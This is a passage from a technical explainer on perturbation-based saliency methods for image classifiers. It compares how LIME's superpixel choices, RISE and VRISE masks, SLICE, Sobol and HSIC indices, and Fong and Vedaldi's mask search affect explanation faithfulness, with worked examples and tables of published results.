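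### Large regions outrank small ones

Because a region's score is a sum over its pixels, a large region with weak evidence can beat a small region with strong evidence. Suppose that a photograph of a bird contains these two regions, and that the replacement removes all the evidence in them:

| Region | Pixels | Evidence per pixel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0.20 |
| Eye | 400 | 0.0004 | 0.16 |

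LIME ranks the sky first, although each pixel of the eye contributes four times as much as a pixel of the sky. If the segmentation algorithm had divided the sky into five regions of 400 pixels, each would have scored 0.04 and the eye would have come first, with no change to the classifier.

Dividing each score by the region's area would put the eye first under either segmentation, but the total score is the right figure for someone who wants to know how much the output would drop without the sky. However, LIME's usual display highlights the top five regions without showing how much of their rank comes from size.

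The default replacement can reverse the effect. If the sky is an even blue, filling it with its own average colour changes nothing, so the sky scores 0 however much the classifier relies on it. Garreau and Mardaoui warn that a region can score near zero for this reason. Segmentation algorithms pick out areas of even colour, so the default replacement makes the least change to the regions they are best at finding.

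Irregular superpixel sizes also make LIME sensitive to image quality. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which grew out of work with medical images, reports that noise disrupts how superpixels form and makes their sizes differ widely, which changes the areas LIME marks as relevant. Zebra stripes and partly hidden objects also lead to poor superpixels. The paper proposes letting the user select the regions by hand.

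### When a border misses the feature

The borders of superpixels can be a problem as well as their size, because they follow changes in colour, and the feature that the classifier uses may begin or end somewhere else.

If a region is too large, evidence for and against the class can cancel out inside it. Suppose the algorithm merges a bird's eye, which contributes 0.16, with 1,600 pixels of dark feathers that each count 0.0001 against the class. The region scores 0.16 − 0.16 = 0, so the explanation omits the eye. If instead a border runs through the middle of the eye, each half scores 0.08, and a region that scores 0.10 outranks both.

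In these additive examples, each region is credited with the evidence inside it, but this fails for a feature that works only as a whole. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that the halving in their shape example occurs even if only a tiny part of the shape falls into the second superpixel. If five pixels of a traffic sign fall into a large superpixel of brick wall, that superpixel scores about 0.5, as much as the one containing the rest of the sign, and LIME highlights the whole wall superpixel.

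### How the algorithms draw superpixels

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, compared four segmentation algorithms.

Quickshift treats every pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position. It links each point to a nearby point in a denser part of this space and cuts links that exceed a maximum distance. Pixels that remain linked form a superpixel. Quickshift's main settings are the maximum distance and the width of the kernel that estimates density. Larger values give fewer, larger regions, but the user cannot set the number of regions directly.

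Felzenszwalb's method starts with every pixel as its own segment. It merges two neighbouring segments if the difference across their border is small compared with the differences inside them. A larger scale setting makes merging easier, and a minimum size removes fragments. The regions usually vary widely in size and shape.

SLIC, short for Simple Linear Iterative Clustering, lets the user choose the approximate number of regions, k. For an image of N pixels it places k centres on a grid with spacing S = √(N/k) and moves each centre slightly, away from any edge. It then assigns every pixel to the centre with the smallest distance

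D = √(d_c² + (d_s/S)² × m²)

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in pixels and m is the compactness setting. Each centre moves to the average colour and position of its pixels, and the process repeats until the centres barely move. Stray pixels then join a neighbouring region.

The value of m can change which superpixel a pixel joins. For example, a 224 by 224 image with k = 49 has S = 32. A pixel might lie 16 pixels from centre A, with a colour difference of 20, and 24 pixels from centre B, with a colour difference of 10. At m = 10 the distances are 20.6 to A and 12.5 to B, so the pixel joins B, which has the more similar colour. At m = 40 they are 28.3 and 31.6, so it joins A, which is nearer. As m grows, the regions approach a plain grid of squares, so a comparison between SLIC and a grid also depends on m.

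Compact Watershed treats the image as a landscape in which strong edges are ridges. It floods the landscape from a set of markers, one per region, and the regions grow until they meet. The plain watershed algorithm only follows the ridges, but the compact version also considers how far each pixel is from its marker, which keeps the regions similar in size.

SLIC and Compact Watershed reduce the size effect because they let the user directly control how regular the superpixels are. However, they also split a large, uniform object into several pieces, each with only part of the object's score.

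### Agreement with human outlines

Schallner and colleagues ran LIME with each algorithm on a network that detects malaria parasites in images of blood cells, with an accuracy of 96% on test images. They chose 100 images of infected cells with a single visible sign of infection. The network classified 85 of them correctly. For these, they compared the top-scoring superpixel with the area that people had marked as most relevant:

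| Algorithm | Mean Jaccard index | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact Watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Quickshift with default settings had the lowest Jaccard index (0.52) and Compact Watershed the highest (0.98), but most of the gap comes from tuning. Schallner and colleagues tuned every algorithm to raise its Jaccard index, and also tested Quickshift with its default settings. Tuning raised Quickshift's score to 0.89.

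The top figures are also surprisingly high, since a superpixel and a hand-marked area would rarely match to within 2% of their combined area. They may be high because the calculation counted the background outside both areas as agreement. If so, a superpixel covering 2% of the image could completely miss a parasite of the same size and still score 0.96, and the test would favour small regions wherever they were.

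The experiment measures agreement with people, not faithfulness to the network. Schallner and colleagues didn't remove the top superpixel to see whether the network changed its answer. They warn against generalising from the malaria results, and think Felzenszwalb's method might do better where the relevant features are large and uneven.

### Regions that follow whole objects

Colour-based algorithms do not identify objects. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, replaced them with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a neural network that outlines objects and their parts. SAM's outlines often overlap because it may outline both a car and its door. Their method, DSEG-LIME, discards regions smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, with the car above the door. It then adds any leftover pixels to the nearest region and runs LIME on the top level of the tree. If the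 user wants more detail, a second round divides the highest-scoring objects into their parts.

The main experiment used 100 ImageNet photographs and a network called EfficientNetB4. Knab and colleagues adjusted the other algorithms to produce about as many regions as SAM, 21 on average, and highlighted at most three per photograph. They also asked 87 people recruited online to rate the explanations of 20 photographs from 1 to 5. These are the results with standard LIME:

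| Measure | SAM | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb | Watershed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion check, of 100 (higher is better) | 72 | 39 | 33 | 43 | 44 |
| Preservation check, of 100 (higher is better) | 77 | 74 | 68 | 71 | 79 |
| Incremental deletion (lower is better) | 1.12 | 0.81 | 1.57 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Compactness (lower means a smaller highlighted area) | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
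| Average rating by users | 4.16 | 3.01 | 1.99 | 3.25 | 2.59 |

The deletion check removes the highlighted regions to test whether the classification changes, and the preservation check keeps only those regions to test whether it stays the same. Incremental deletion runs the deletion test in MIF order and stops when the class changes.

The first three rows concern faithfulness, and only the deletion check clearly favours SAM. Watershed did slightly better on preservation. On incremental deletion, SAM did worse than SLIC and Watershed with standard LIME, but better than every other algorithm with three modified versions of LIME, where it scored between 0.44 and 0.50. SAM's lead over SLIC in the deletion check also varied by network: 33 photographs for EfficientNetB4, 16 for ResNet-101, 8 for a vision transformer and 3 for ConvNeXt.

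Part of the lead may come from how much SAM's regions contain. The explanations cover more of the image, and removing a whole dog removes every cue in it that the network might use, such as the ears, nose or fur. A high score in the deletion check therefore supports the claim that the evidence lies somewhere in the dog, but doesn't show that the dog's outline is the right unit. The second round of DSEG-LIME could narrow the evidence down, but the main experiment used only the top level.

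Participants judged how well the explanations fitted the predicted class, and they picked SAM's as the best in 1,042 of 1,740 comparisons. They could not know what the network used, so their ratings measure human preference. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that explanations people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works, and that SAM may do worse than older algorithms where recognising the meaningful features takes specialist knowledge.

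### Regions from the classifier's own activations

In *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) take the regions from the classifier itself. They enlarge the feature maps from several layers to the size of the image, so that each pixel has one long list of activations. The k-means clustering algorithm then groups pixels with similar lists, usually into five clusters. They call the results Neuro-Activated Superpixels (NAS).

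In one example with a person beside a car, SLIC and Felzenszwalb's method follow the edges and isolate parts of the person, while NAS puts her in the same cluster as the wheels. The network had learned ten classes, none of them human, and Boubekki and colleagues conclude that it doesn't treat the person as a separate piece of information. That is plausible, but the result depends on the settings, because the person gets her own region with ten clusters or a different selection of layers. Similar activations also don't prove that two areas have the same influence on the output, since later layers may discard much of what earlier ones represent.

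Boubekki and colleagues tested NAS with explanation methods other than LIME, averaging each method's pixel scores within each region. One experiment on 1,000 photographs measured faithfulness by the LIF area, scaled to a maximum of 100. For layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network, the score rose from 25 to 69 with SLIC regions and to 61 with NAS. For Integrated Gradients, it fell from 48 to 42 with SLIC and to 47 with NAS. These results give no clear reason to prefer the network's own regions. Boubekki and colleagues question the measure rather than the regions, partly because the best score for one photograph came from removing the bird first, after which the network still recognised the bird's shape.

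The other main experiment again measured agreement with people, this time on the location of birds. For Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, the share of maps whose box overlapped the human-drawn box by at least 70% rose from 9.9% to 31.0% with NAS, but only to 11.0% with SLIC. On the network VGG16, however, NAS lowered the figure for layer-wise relevance propagation from 44.9% to 36.7%, although Boubekki and colleagues describe the gain at this threshold as consistent across methods and networks.

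NAS also needs access to those activations, so it gives up LIME's ability to explain any classifier from its outputs alone.

### Regions made for people

Ribeiro and colleagues require LIME's regions to be understandable to people, regardless of the features the model uses. Such regions can therefore hide those features. If a network relies on a faint texture that covers half of a dog and half of the lawn, the "dog" and "lawn" regions will share the score, and nothing in the map will suggest texture. Ribeiro and colleagues concede a stronger case, in which a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No pattern of visible and hidden superpixels can explain that label, because the tone is everywhere in the image.

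"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, argues that an explanation made up of hundreds or thousands of small contributions doesn't help anyone understand a prediction, even if every number is correct. A region that nobody can describe gives the reader no reason to trust or distrust the model.

Their best-known experiment supports this reply. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to recognise snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

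Snow is an easy case, however, because it forms large, even areas that any segmentation algorithm will separate from a dog. The experiment shows that people can recognize a cue that fits the superpixels, but it doesn't show that LIME would reveal a cue that doesn't fit them. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested faithfulness directly, and LIME recovered over 90% of the features that simple classifiers used. But those classifiers judged book and DVD reviews, so the test involved no segmentation.

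"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, suggests checking each explanation by how well the linear model fits the altered images. A poor fit is a useful warning, but a good fit doesn't show that the regions were well chosen. An additive classifier with a fixed replacement colour gives a perfect fit under every segmentation, including one that merges the eye with the feathers and gives the merged region a weight of zero.

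The reply justifies showing readable regions to the user, but the experiment need not use the same regions. One could run LIME twice with the same fixed replacement, once on whole objects and once on small, even regions, and then add up the scores of the small regions inside each object. For an additive classifier, each sum would match the object's score. A large mismatch would suggest that the effect of one part of the object depends on the others, and a few high scores among many low ones would show where in the object the evidence lies.

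### Different answers from run to run

LIME's coefficients also vary between runs on the same photograph with the same superpixels, because each run randomly chooses which superpixels to hide. The random error of a coefficient is roughly 2s/√n, where n is the number of altered images and s is the typical variation in the output that the superpixel doesn't account for. With n = 1,000 and s = 0.2, the error is about 0.013. The estimate for a superpixel with a true coefficient of 0.05 will almost always be positive, but the estimate for one with a true coefficient of 0.01 will be negative in about one run in five. Halving the error takes four times as many altered images.

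Finer segmentations make this worse because they divide the same evidence into smaller coefficients. If only two or three superpixels matter much, a display of the top five also includes some whose rank, or even sign, depends largely on chance. In *SLICE*, Bora, Terhörst and colleagues show a case where superpixels among the top five in favour of "Egyptian cat" in one run ranked among the top five against it in another.

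Their method, Stabilized LIME for Consistent Explanations (SLICE), has two parts. The first removes superpixels with unstable signs. It draws 10,000 random resamples from the altered images and their outputs, fits a linear model to each, and estimates the probabilities p₊ and p₋ that a superpixel's coefficient is positive or negative. The sign entropy is

H = −p₊ log₂ p₊ − p₋ log₂ p₋

The entropy of a superpixel's sign is 0 if the sign never changes, 0.47 if it is positive nine times in ten, and 1 if both signs are equally likely. SLICE excludes every superpixel with an entropy above 0, leaves it unaltered in later rounds, and repeats the procedure until only stable ones remain. The second part of SLICE replaces superpixels removed in a perturbation with blurred copies, and selects the blur strength at which a linear model best fits the classifier's outputs.

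Bora and colleagues tested SLICE on 50 photographs from each of two collections, running it 20 times on each photograph with each of two networks. Its signs and ranks were significantly more consistent than LIME's in all four combinations of collection and network. The blur alone produced most of the improvement.

The blur in SLICE mixes each pixel only with those up to two pixels away, so a blurred eye still looks like an eye. SLICE therefore measures how a classifier responds when a region loses its fine detail, rather than when the region disappears, as in LIME. If the classifier relies on an object's overall shape, its output may hardly change under the blur, and a small, nearly linear change is easier to measure consistently.

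SLICE did better than LIME on both faithfulness tests, deletion and insertion, but the median differences were at most 0.01. A related test by Bora and colleagues used SLICE's own blur as the replacement, which favours SLICE because it is fitted to blurred images. SLICE was also slower, taking 89 seconds per photograph with one network and 45 with the other, compared with 19 and 12 for LIME.

SLICE does not change the segmentation, which also has a large effect on stability. When Knab and colleagues ran SLICE on 50 photographs, an average of 31.3 Quickshift superpixels changed sign during the computation, compared with 2.6 of SAM's regions. Part of this difference arises because Quickshift produced more regions. SAM's regions are more stable, but they give a coarser map, in which a whole animal may receive a single score.

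## RISE: random grids with soft edges

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, hides many regions at once, as LIME does, but its regions are grid cells that don't depend on the photograph's content. It softens the cells' edges and shifts the grid's position from one altered image to the next. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the method in *RISE* in June 2018, partly because they thought superpixels might not capture the right regions.

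### From random grids to a map

For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the original procedure is:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 zeros and ones by tossing a fair coin for every cell.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between the centres of neighbouring cells with intermediate values. Each cell is now about 37 pixels wide.
3. Cut out a piece of 224 by 224 pixels, starting at a random point up to 32 pixels from the top and left edges. This shifts the grid.
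4. Multiply the photograph by this mask. Pixels keep their brightness where the mask is 1 and fade to zero where it is 0.
5. Run the model on the result and record the output for the class.
6. After N masks, average the masks, giving each one a weight equal to its output.

The score of pixel u is

S(u) = (1 / (p × N)) × Σ f(x ⊙ M_k) × M_k(u)

where M_k is the k-th mask, f is the output and p is the probability that a cell stays visible, here 0.5. The masks don't depend on the class, so the same runs give a map for every class. In one example, a network found both sheep and a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training photographs contained few black sheep.

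As Covert and colleagues note, if one ignores the soft edges, S(u) is the average output over the altered images in which pixel u is visible. With equal weights, LIME's coefficient is twice the difference between this average and the average over all altered images. Given enough runs, the two methods would therefore rank the cells identically if they used the same hard-edged cells and the same replacement.

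With fewer runs, the formula adds some noise of its own, because it divides by the expected number of masks that show a pixel instead of the actual number. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.8 for every image. After 8,000 masks with hard-edged cells, a cell that was visible 4,050 times scores 0.81, and one that was visible 3,950 times scores 0.79. The typical size of this error is the average output divided by √N. Petsiuk and colleagues show several noisy maps, which they attribute to the limited number of masks, and they found the problem especially in photographs with objects of different sizes. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey, nevertheless describes RISE's maps as smooth and noise-free.

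### What the soft edges and the shifts do

The map is a weighted sum of masks, so any pattern that all the masks share will appear in it. With hard edges and no shifts, every mask has the same grid lines, and the map consists of 49 flat squares. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, shows the effect of removing the soft edges and shifts from RISE. Soft edges alone turn the borders of the squares into slopes, but the slopes lie in the same place in every mask, so the grid lines are still visible in the map. The shifts move the lines from mask to mask, so they average out.

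Petsiuk and colleagues also wanted soft edges so that the altered photograph would not contain sharp artificial borders, which the network might react to.

The cost is a wider blur than hard-edged cells would produce. Take an additive model in which one pixel carries all the evidence, and suppose that dimming the pixel reduces its contribution in proportion. Any other pixel then gains score to the extent that the two tend to be bright in the same masks. If the shifts cover a full cell, the score along a row falls off like this, relative to its peak:

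| Distance in cell widths | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard edges | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft edges | 1 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0 |

When the cells are 37 pixels wide, a pixel 37 pixels away from the evidence still gets a quarter of the peak score. The masks make the map look smooth, whether or not the evidence is spread out.

A soft edge also hides less from the network than it seems to. Sakowicz dimmed 50 ImageNet photographs evenly and found that at 40% of the original brightness, the network ranked the correct class first in 90% of them. The network can therefore still use half-dark pixels around a visible cell, and a mask with half of its cells switched off may leave much more than half of the photograph usable.

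### The results of 2018

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with three other methods on the ImageNet validation photographs, using deletion and insertion. Their deletion test replaced pixels with a constant value, and their insertion test started from a blurred copy of the photograph. These are the results for a network called ResNet50:

| Method | Model runs | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
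|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square, 64 pixels wide | 441 | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | uses the network's internals | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.108 | 0.727 |

The count for the sliding square follows from its stride of 8 pixels, with no border. The four methods ranked in the same order on VGG16, where RISE used 4,000 masks. There, RISE beat LIME on deletion by only 0.003, about as much as RISE's own scores varied between runs.

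Petsiuk and colleagues attribute LIME's lower scores to its superpixels. But LIME also used an eighth as many runs as RISE on ResNet50, and its masks had hard edges and weren't shifted, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered.

They also used the "pointing game", another measure of agreement with people, which counts a hit when the highest point of the map lies inside a box someone drew around an object of the class. On VOC07, a collection of everyday scenes, RISE had a hit rate of 87.3% with VGG16, compared with 80.0% for the best method that uses the network's internals. With ResNet50 its hit rate was 88.9%, slightly below the 90.6% of the best such method.

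### Large cells and small cells

RISE needs more runs when the grid cells are smaller. According to Sakowicz, about 300 masks usually suffice for a coarse grid, while a fine one can take thousands or tens of thousands. He found that maps from grids with fewer than 6 cells per side converge quickly but are imprecise. With more than 12 cells per side, the maps stay noisy unless RISE uses more than 10,000 masks.

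The number of runs needed rises so fast because halving the side of the cells divides evenly spread evidence among four times as many cells, so each has a quarter of the effect. The error, average output/√N, does not depend on cell size. For the evidence to stand out as clearly as before, the error must also fall to a quarter, which takes 16 times as many runs.

Masks with small cells also rarely show a large feature in full. A 64×64-pixel feature aligned with a grid of 32-pixel cells covers four cells. If each cell is visible with probability 1/2, one mask in 16 shows the whole feature, or about 500 of 8,000. With 16-pixel cells, the feature covers 16 cells and only one mask in 65,536 shows all of it, so probably none of the 8,000 masks will. LIME has the same weakness when a shape touches many superpixels. This matters less if the network can recognise the feature from a part.

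Sakowicz measured the effect of cell size on 200 ImageNet photographs with ResNet50. He used 4,000 masks per map and made seven maps of each photograph. With half of the cells visible, RISE scored:

| Grid | Deletion | Insertion | Pointing game | Variation of insertion between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.126 | 0.628 | 71% | 0.015 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.110 | 0.643 | 79% | 0.016 |
| 7 × 7 | 0.099 | 0.658 | 85% | 0.022 |
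| 9 × 9 | 0.093 | 0.661 | 86% | 0.028 |

Finer grids scored better on all three tests, but the gains beyond 7 by 7 were small and the results varied more between runs. The finest grid tested was 9 by 9, coarser than those for which Sakowicz describes the noise as a serious problem.

Another drawback of very coarse grids is that some masks hide the whole photograph or none of it. In a 3 by 3 grid whose cells are each visible with probability 0.1, about 39% of the masks hide everything. Sakowicz redraws such masks, which made maps from coarse grids converge sooner. Such masks practically never occur at the original setting, a 7 by 7 grid whose cells are each visible with probability 0.5.

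### VRISE: irregular cells instead of squares

Sakowicz wanted better maps from large cells, which need fewer runs. His method, VRISE, replaces the square grid with a Voronoi mesh, made by scattering points at random over the image and assigning every pixel to its nearest point. The resulting polygons vary in shape and size. Like RISE's squares, and unlike superpixels, they don't depend on the content of the photograph.

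VRISE draws the mesh at the full size of the image, switches off a random selection of cells and softens the edges with a Gaussian blur. It uses many different meshes instead of shifting the masks, so that no set of borders dominates the map. Sakowicz found that it takes at least 100 meshes to match the quality of RISE's shifted grid, and that using more adds little.

His largest test covered all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, with 1,000 meshes of 49 cells each and the same number of masks as the original RISE experiments. The results are averages over three runs:

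| Network and method | Deletion | Insertion | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, RISE | 0.099 | 0.658 | 87.3% |
| ResNet50, VRISE | 0.092 | 0.666 | 86.0% |
| VGG16, RISE | 0.088 | 0.597 | 86.0% |
| VGG16, VRISE | 0.081 | 0.604 | 84.5% |

VRISE did slightly better than RISE on deletion and insertion with both networks, but slightly worse in the pointing game. The gain on insertion was only about 1%. Sakowicz's own run of RISE scored much lower on insertion than the original paper reports, 0.658 instead of 0.727 for ResNet50. He ruled out several possible causes but didn't find the right one, so VRISE's scores can be compared only with his own run of RISE.

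In the test on 200 photographs, VRISE improved the pointing game only when the cells were large:

| Cells | RISE, 25% visible | VRISE, 25% visible | RISE, 50% visible | VRISE, 50% visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 77.3% | 81.2% | 71.3% | 75.9% |
| 25 | 83.8% | 83.9% | 78.9% | 80.7% |
| 49 | 88.7% | 87.7% | 85.4% | 80.7% |
| 81 | 90.3% | 87.3% | 85.9% | 83.5% |

With 16 cells, the gain is eight or nine photographs out of 200. VRISE with 16 cells still did worse than plain RISE with 49, so the irregular shapes only partly offset the harm from using large cells.

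It is also unclear how much of VRISE's advantage comes from the shape of its cells. Sakowicz set VRISE's Gaussian blur to match RISE's soft edges as closely as possible, but the match was imperfect. In an earlier experiment with two photographs and many settings, he found that the strength of the blur affected the improvement far more than the Voronoi cells did. RISE can't adjust its blur separately from its cell size, and he left a version that can to future work. Until someone compares VRISE with such a version, its small gains on deletion and insertion are weak evidence for irregular cells. VRISE also takes longer to make its masks.

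### Feature slicing

Sakowicz describes two side effects of random masks in both RISE and VRISE. The first, which he calls feature slicing, happens when a border cuts through a feature. The parts may be unrecognisable on their own, and masks seldom show them together, so the feature scores too low.

He demonstrated this with one classifier and one photograph of several goldfish. He built a mesh by hand in which every fish had its own cell, and left each cell visible with probability 0.125. A fish in the middle scored highest. He then added a point to the mesh so that a border ran through that fish, and the highest score moved to another fish at the bottom right. When he ran a border through that fish too, the highest score returned to a piece of the first one. When the maps were shown on a common colour scale, hardly anything stood out in the last one.

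Suppose a photograph contains a single fish, and the network outputs 1 when the whole fish is visible and 0 otherwise. If no border cuts the fish, it scores 1. If a border cuts it in two, each half scores 0.125, because the other half is visible in only one in eight of the masks that show that half.

RISE's shifts and VRISE's many meshes reduce the problem by moving the cuts, so a small feature is whole in at least some masks. They don't help with features larger than the cells, since every grid cuts those somewhere.

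### Saliency misattribution

The second effect, saliency misattribution, occurs when irrelevant areas get credit for features visible at the same time. RISE adds each whole mask to the map with a single weight, so when a mask leaves both a dog and the empty wall beside it visible, a high output raises the saliency of both equally.

Sakowicz illustrates this with a photograph divided into three cells, which hold a dog, a cat and nothing of interest. The following numbers are an invented version of his example. Suppose that the output for "dog" is 0.9 when the dog is visible without the cat, 0.5 when both are visible and 0 when the dog is hidden. After very many masks, the scores for "dog" are:

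| Probability that a cell is visible | Dog | Empty cell | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The empty cell always scores above zero, and its score gets closer to the dog's as each mask leaves more cells visible. The cat scores lower than the empty cell because a visible cat lowers the probability of "dog".

Using more masks reduces misattribution, as Sakowicz says, but only the random part, which makes some irrelevant cells score higher than others. The scores in the table are the values the formula converges to, so more masks would not change them. An irrelevant cell gets the average output over all masks, so a reader should compare scores with that average and not with zero. Rescaling the map so that its lowest score becomes zero doesn't solve this if some cells count against the class, as the cat does here.

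Leaving most cells visible can also distort which parts of an object score highest. In a photograph of a bull mastiff, the dog's eyes and snout received the lowest scores when most cells were visible. Those features also raised the probabilities of "pug" and "Shih-Tzu", two other short-faced breeds. Maps made with fewer visible cells didn't give the eyes and snout such low scores. Sakowicz recommends leaving between 20% and 50% of the cells visible. He suspects that explaining the classifier's outputs before softmax would reduce the problem, but he didn't test this.

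### Superpixels at several scales

If superpixels cause the fault in LIME's maps, using them in RISE's procedure should make RISE worse. The Morphological Fragmental Perturbation Pyramid (MFPP), a 2020 method by Yang and colleagues, combines the two. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) describes MFPP as similar to RISE except that its regions come from segmentations of the image at several scales. Some masks hide large fragments and others small ones, and the map combines them.

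Using several scales avoids having to choose one cell size. A coarse segmentation may keep a feature whole that a fine one would split, while the fine one can locate evidence more precisely. How well this works depends on the classifier. Suppose the output is 1 when a whole feature is visible and 0 otherwise, and the feature lies inside one coarse fragment but fills four fine ones. If each fragment is visible half the time and both scales count equally, pixels in the feature score 0.56, the rest of the coarse fragment scores 0.53, and everything else scores 0.28. The coarse scale separates the right area from the rest of the image, but the fine scale adds almost nothing because all four pieces are rarely visible together. If each piece contributed evidence by itself, the fine scale would separate the feature from its surroundings much better.

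### Sobol and HSIC: more from each run

RISE needs thousands of runs partly because it only averages the masks. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, instead ask how much of the variation in the output each region accounts for. Engineers use the same measures, called Sobol indices, to find out which inputs of a physical simulation matter. There are two for each region i:

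- First-order index: S(i) = Var(average output given the state of i) / Var(output)
- Total index: T(i) = average of Var(output when only i varies) / Var(output)

The first-order index measures the region's effect by itself. The total index, which the method uses for the map, also includes the region's interactions with other regions. The first headlamp classifier outputs 0.9 if at least one lamp is visible and 0.1 if neither is. With each lamp visible half of the time, the variance of the output is 0.8² × 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.12. A lamp accounts for 0.04 of this by itself and for 0.08 if its interaction with the other lamp is included, so its first-order index is 1/3 and its total index is 2/3. The indices differ because the lamps interact. A patch of empty road scores 0 on both, so the map doesn't have RISE's raised background.

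But variances are never negative, so the map doesn't distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it. In the example with the dog and the cat, both animals would have positive scores for "dog". The indices are also the same for the classifier that needs both headlamps and the one that needs only one.

Fel and colleagues allow each region to be partly visible, and they choose the masks from a sequence that covers the possible combinations more evenly than random sampling would. They report explanations at least as good as the best earlier ones, with about half as many runs. The estimate still takes many runs. According to *Making Sense of Dependence*, p samples for d regions take p × (d + 2) runs. With a 7 by 7 grid, each sample takes 51 runs, so the 8,000 runs used by RISE would be enough for about 157 samples.

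*Making Sense of Dependence* reduces the cost to one run per sample with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a measure of how strongly two quantities depend on each other. The method tosses a fair coin for each cell of a 7 by 7 grid, blackens the hidden cells and compares the outputs in pairs. The similarity of two outputs is 1 if they are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With the settings in the paper, the score of region i works out as

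HSIC(i) = ¼ × (average similarity when two masks agree on i − average similarity when they disagree on i)

Two masks agree on a region if both show it or both hide it. If the region has no influence, agreement on it doesn't affect how similar the outputs are, and the region scores 0. For the first headlamp classifier, let similarity be 1 when two outputs are equal and 0 when they differ. The average similarity is then 0.75 when two masks agree on lamp A and 0.5 when they disagree, so the lamp scores 0.0625. The method needs so few runs because each one is used in the comparison for all 49 regions. Like the Sobol indices, HSIC doesn't show whether a region raises or lowers the classifier's output.

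The paper tested HSIC with 764 and with 1,536 runs on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For ResNet50, the results were:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.186 | 0.472 | 6.5 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.4 |
| Sobol | 0.121 | 0.370 | 5.3 |
| HSIC, 764 runs | 0.106 | 0.470 | 1.0 |
| HSIC, 1,536 runs | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.7 |

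Of these methods, HSIC had the best deletion score and RISE had the best insertion score on all four networks tested. Doubling the number of HSIC runs changed little. HSIC's speed is a clearer advantage than its faithfulness, because the two scores rank different methods first. RISE's insertion score for ResNet50 is lower here than in Sakowicz's test or the original paper, so such scores are only comparable within one experiment.

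In another test, on 100 photographs, HSIC's ranking of the cells approached the ranking from 13,000 runs in far fewer runs than RISE's and Sobol's did. HSIC's ranking is therefore stable after few runs, though it can still be wrong.

HSIC uses a fixed grid, without RISE's soft edges or random shifts. It smooths the finished map by interpolation, but the map is still based on 49 scores, and a grid line that cuts through a feature does so in every mask. Scoring pairs of cells can partly make up for this. A pair's score is the score of the two cells together minus their separate scores, and calculating it requires no further runs of the classifier. In a photograph of a puma, the pair of cells containing the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the best single cell, which covered an eye and the forehead, scored 8.2. This photograph was chosen as an illustration, and the paper notes that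 many others show no significant interactions.

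## Masks found by search instead of fixed in advance

Squares, superpixels and random grids have borders fixed before the classifier runs, and a badly placed border can split a feature or merge it with its surroundings. The alternative is to search for the pixels that jointly affect the classifier's output. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest part of a photograph whose removal stops a network from recognising the object. Their search still depends on assumptions about shape, which enter through the penalties used to keep the mask sensible.

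### The objective

The method keeps the photograph sharp where the mask m is 1 and blurs it heavily where m is 0. It starts from a soft-edged circle in the middle of the image and adjusts the mask in 300 steps, using the network's gradient to reduce this total:

λ₁ × Σ (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ × Σ |∇m(u)|^β + f(partly blurred photograph)

The first sum measures how much of the image the mask removes. In the second, ∇m(u) is the change in the mask between neighbouring positions, so ragged or abrupt edges increase the sum. The last term is the probability of the class, averaged over small random shifts of the photograph. The user chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂ and the power β.

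Fong and Vedaldi call this the deletion game. In their preservation game, the search is instead for the smallest area that keeps the probability high. For the classifier that needs only one of two headlamps, the smallest area to keep is either lamp, and the smallest area to remove is both. For the classifier that needs both lamps, the smallest area to keep is both, and the smallest area to remove is either one. Running both games therefore distinguishes the two classifiers, which Shapley values cannot do. However, a single mask may show one lamp and omit an equally good one.

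### Why an unconstrained mask finds nonsense

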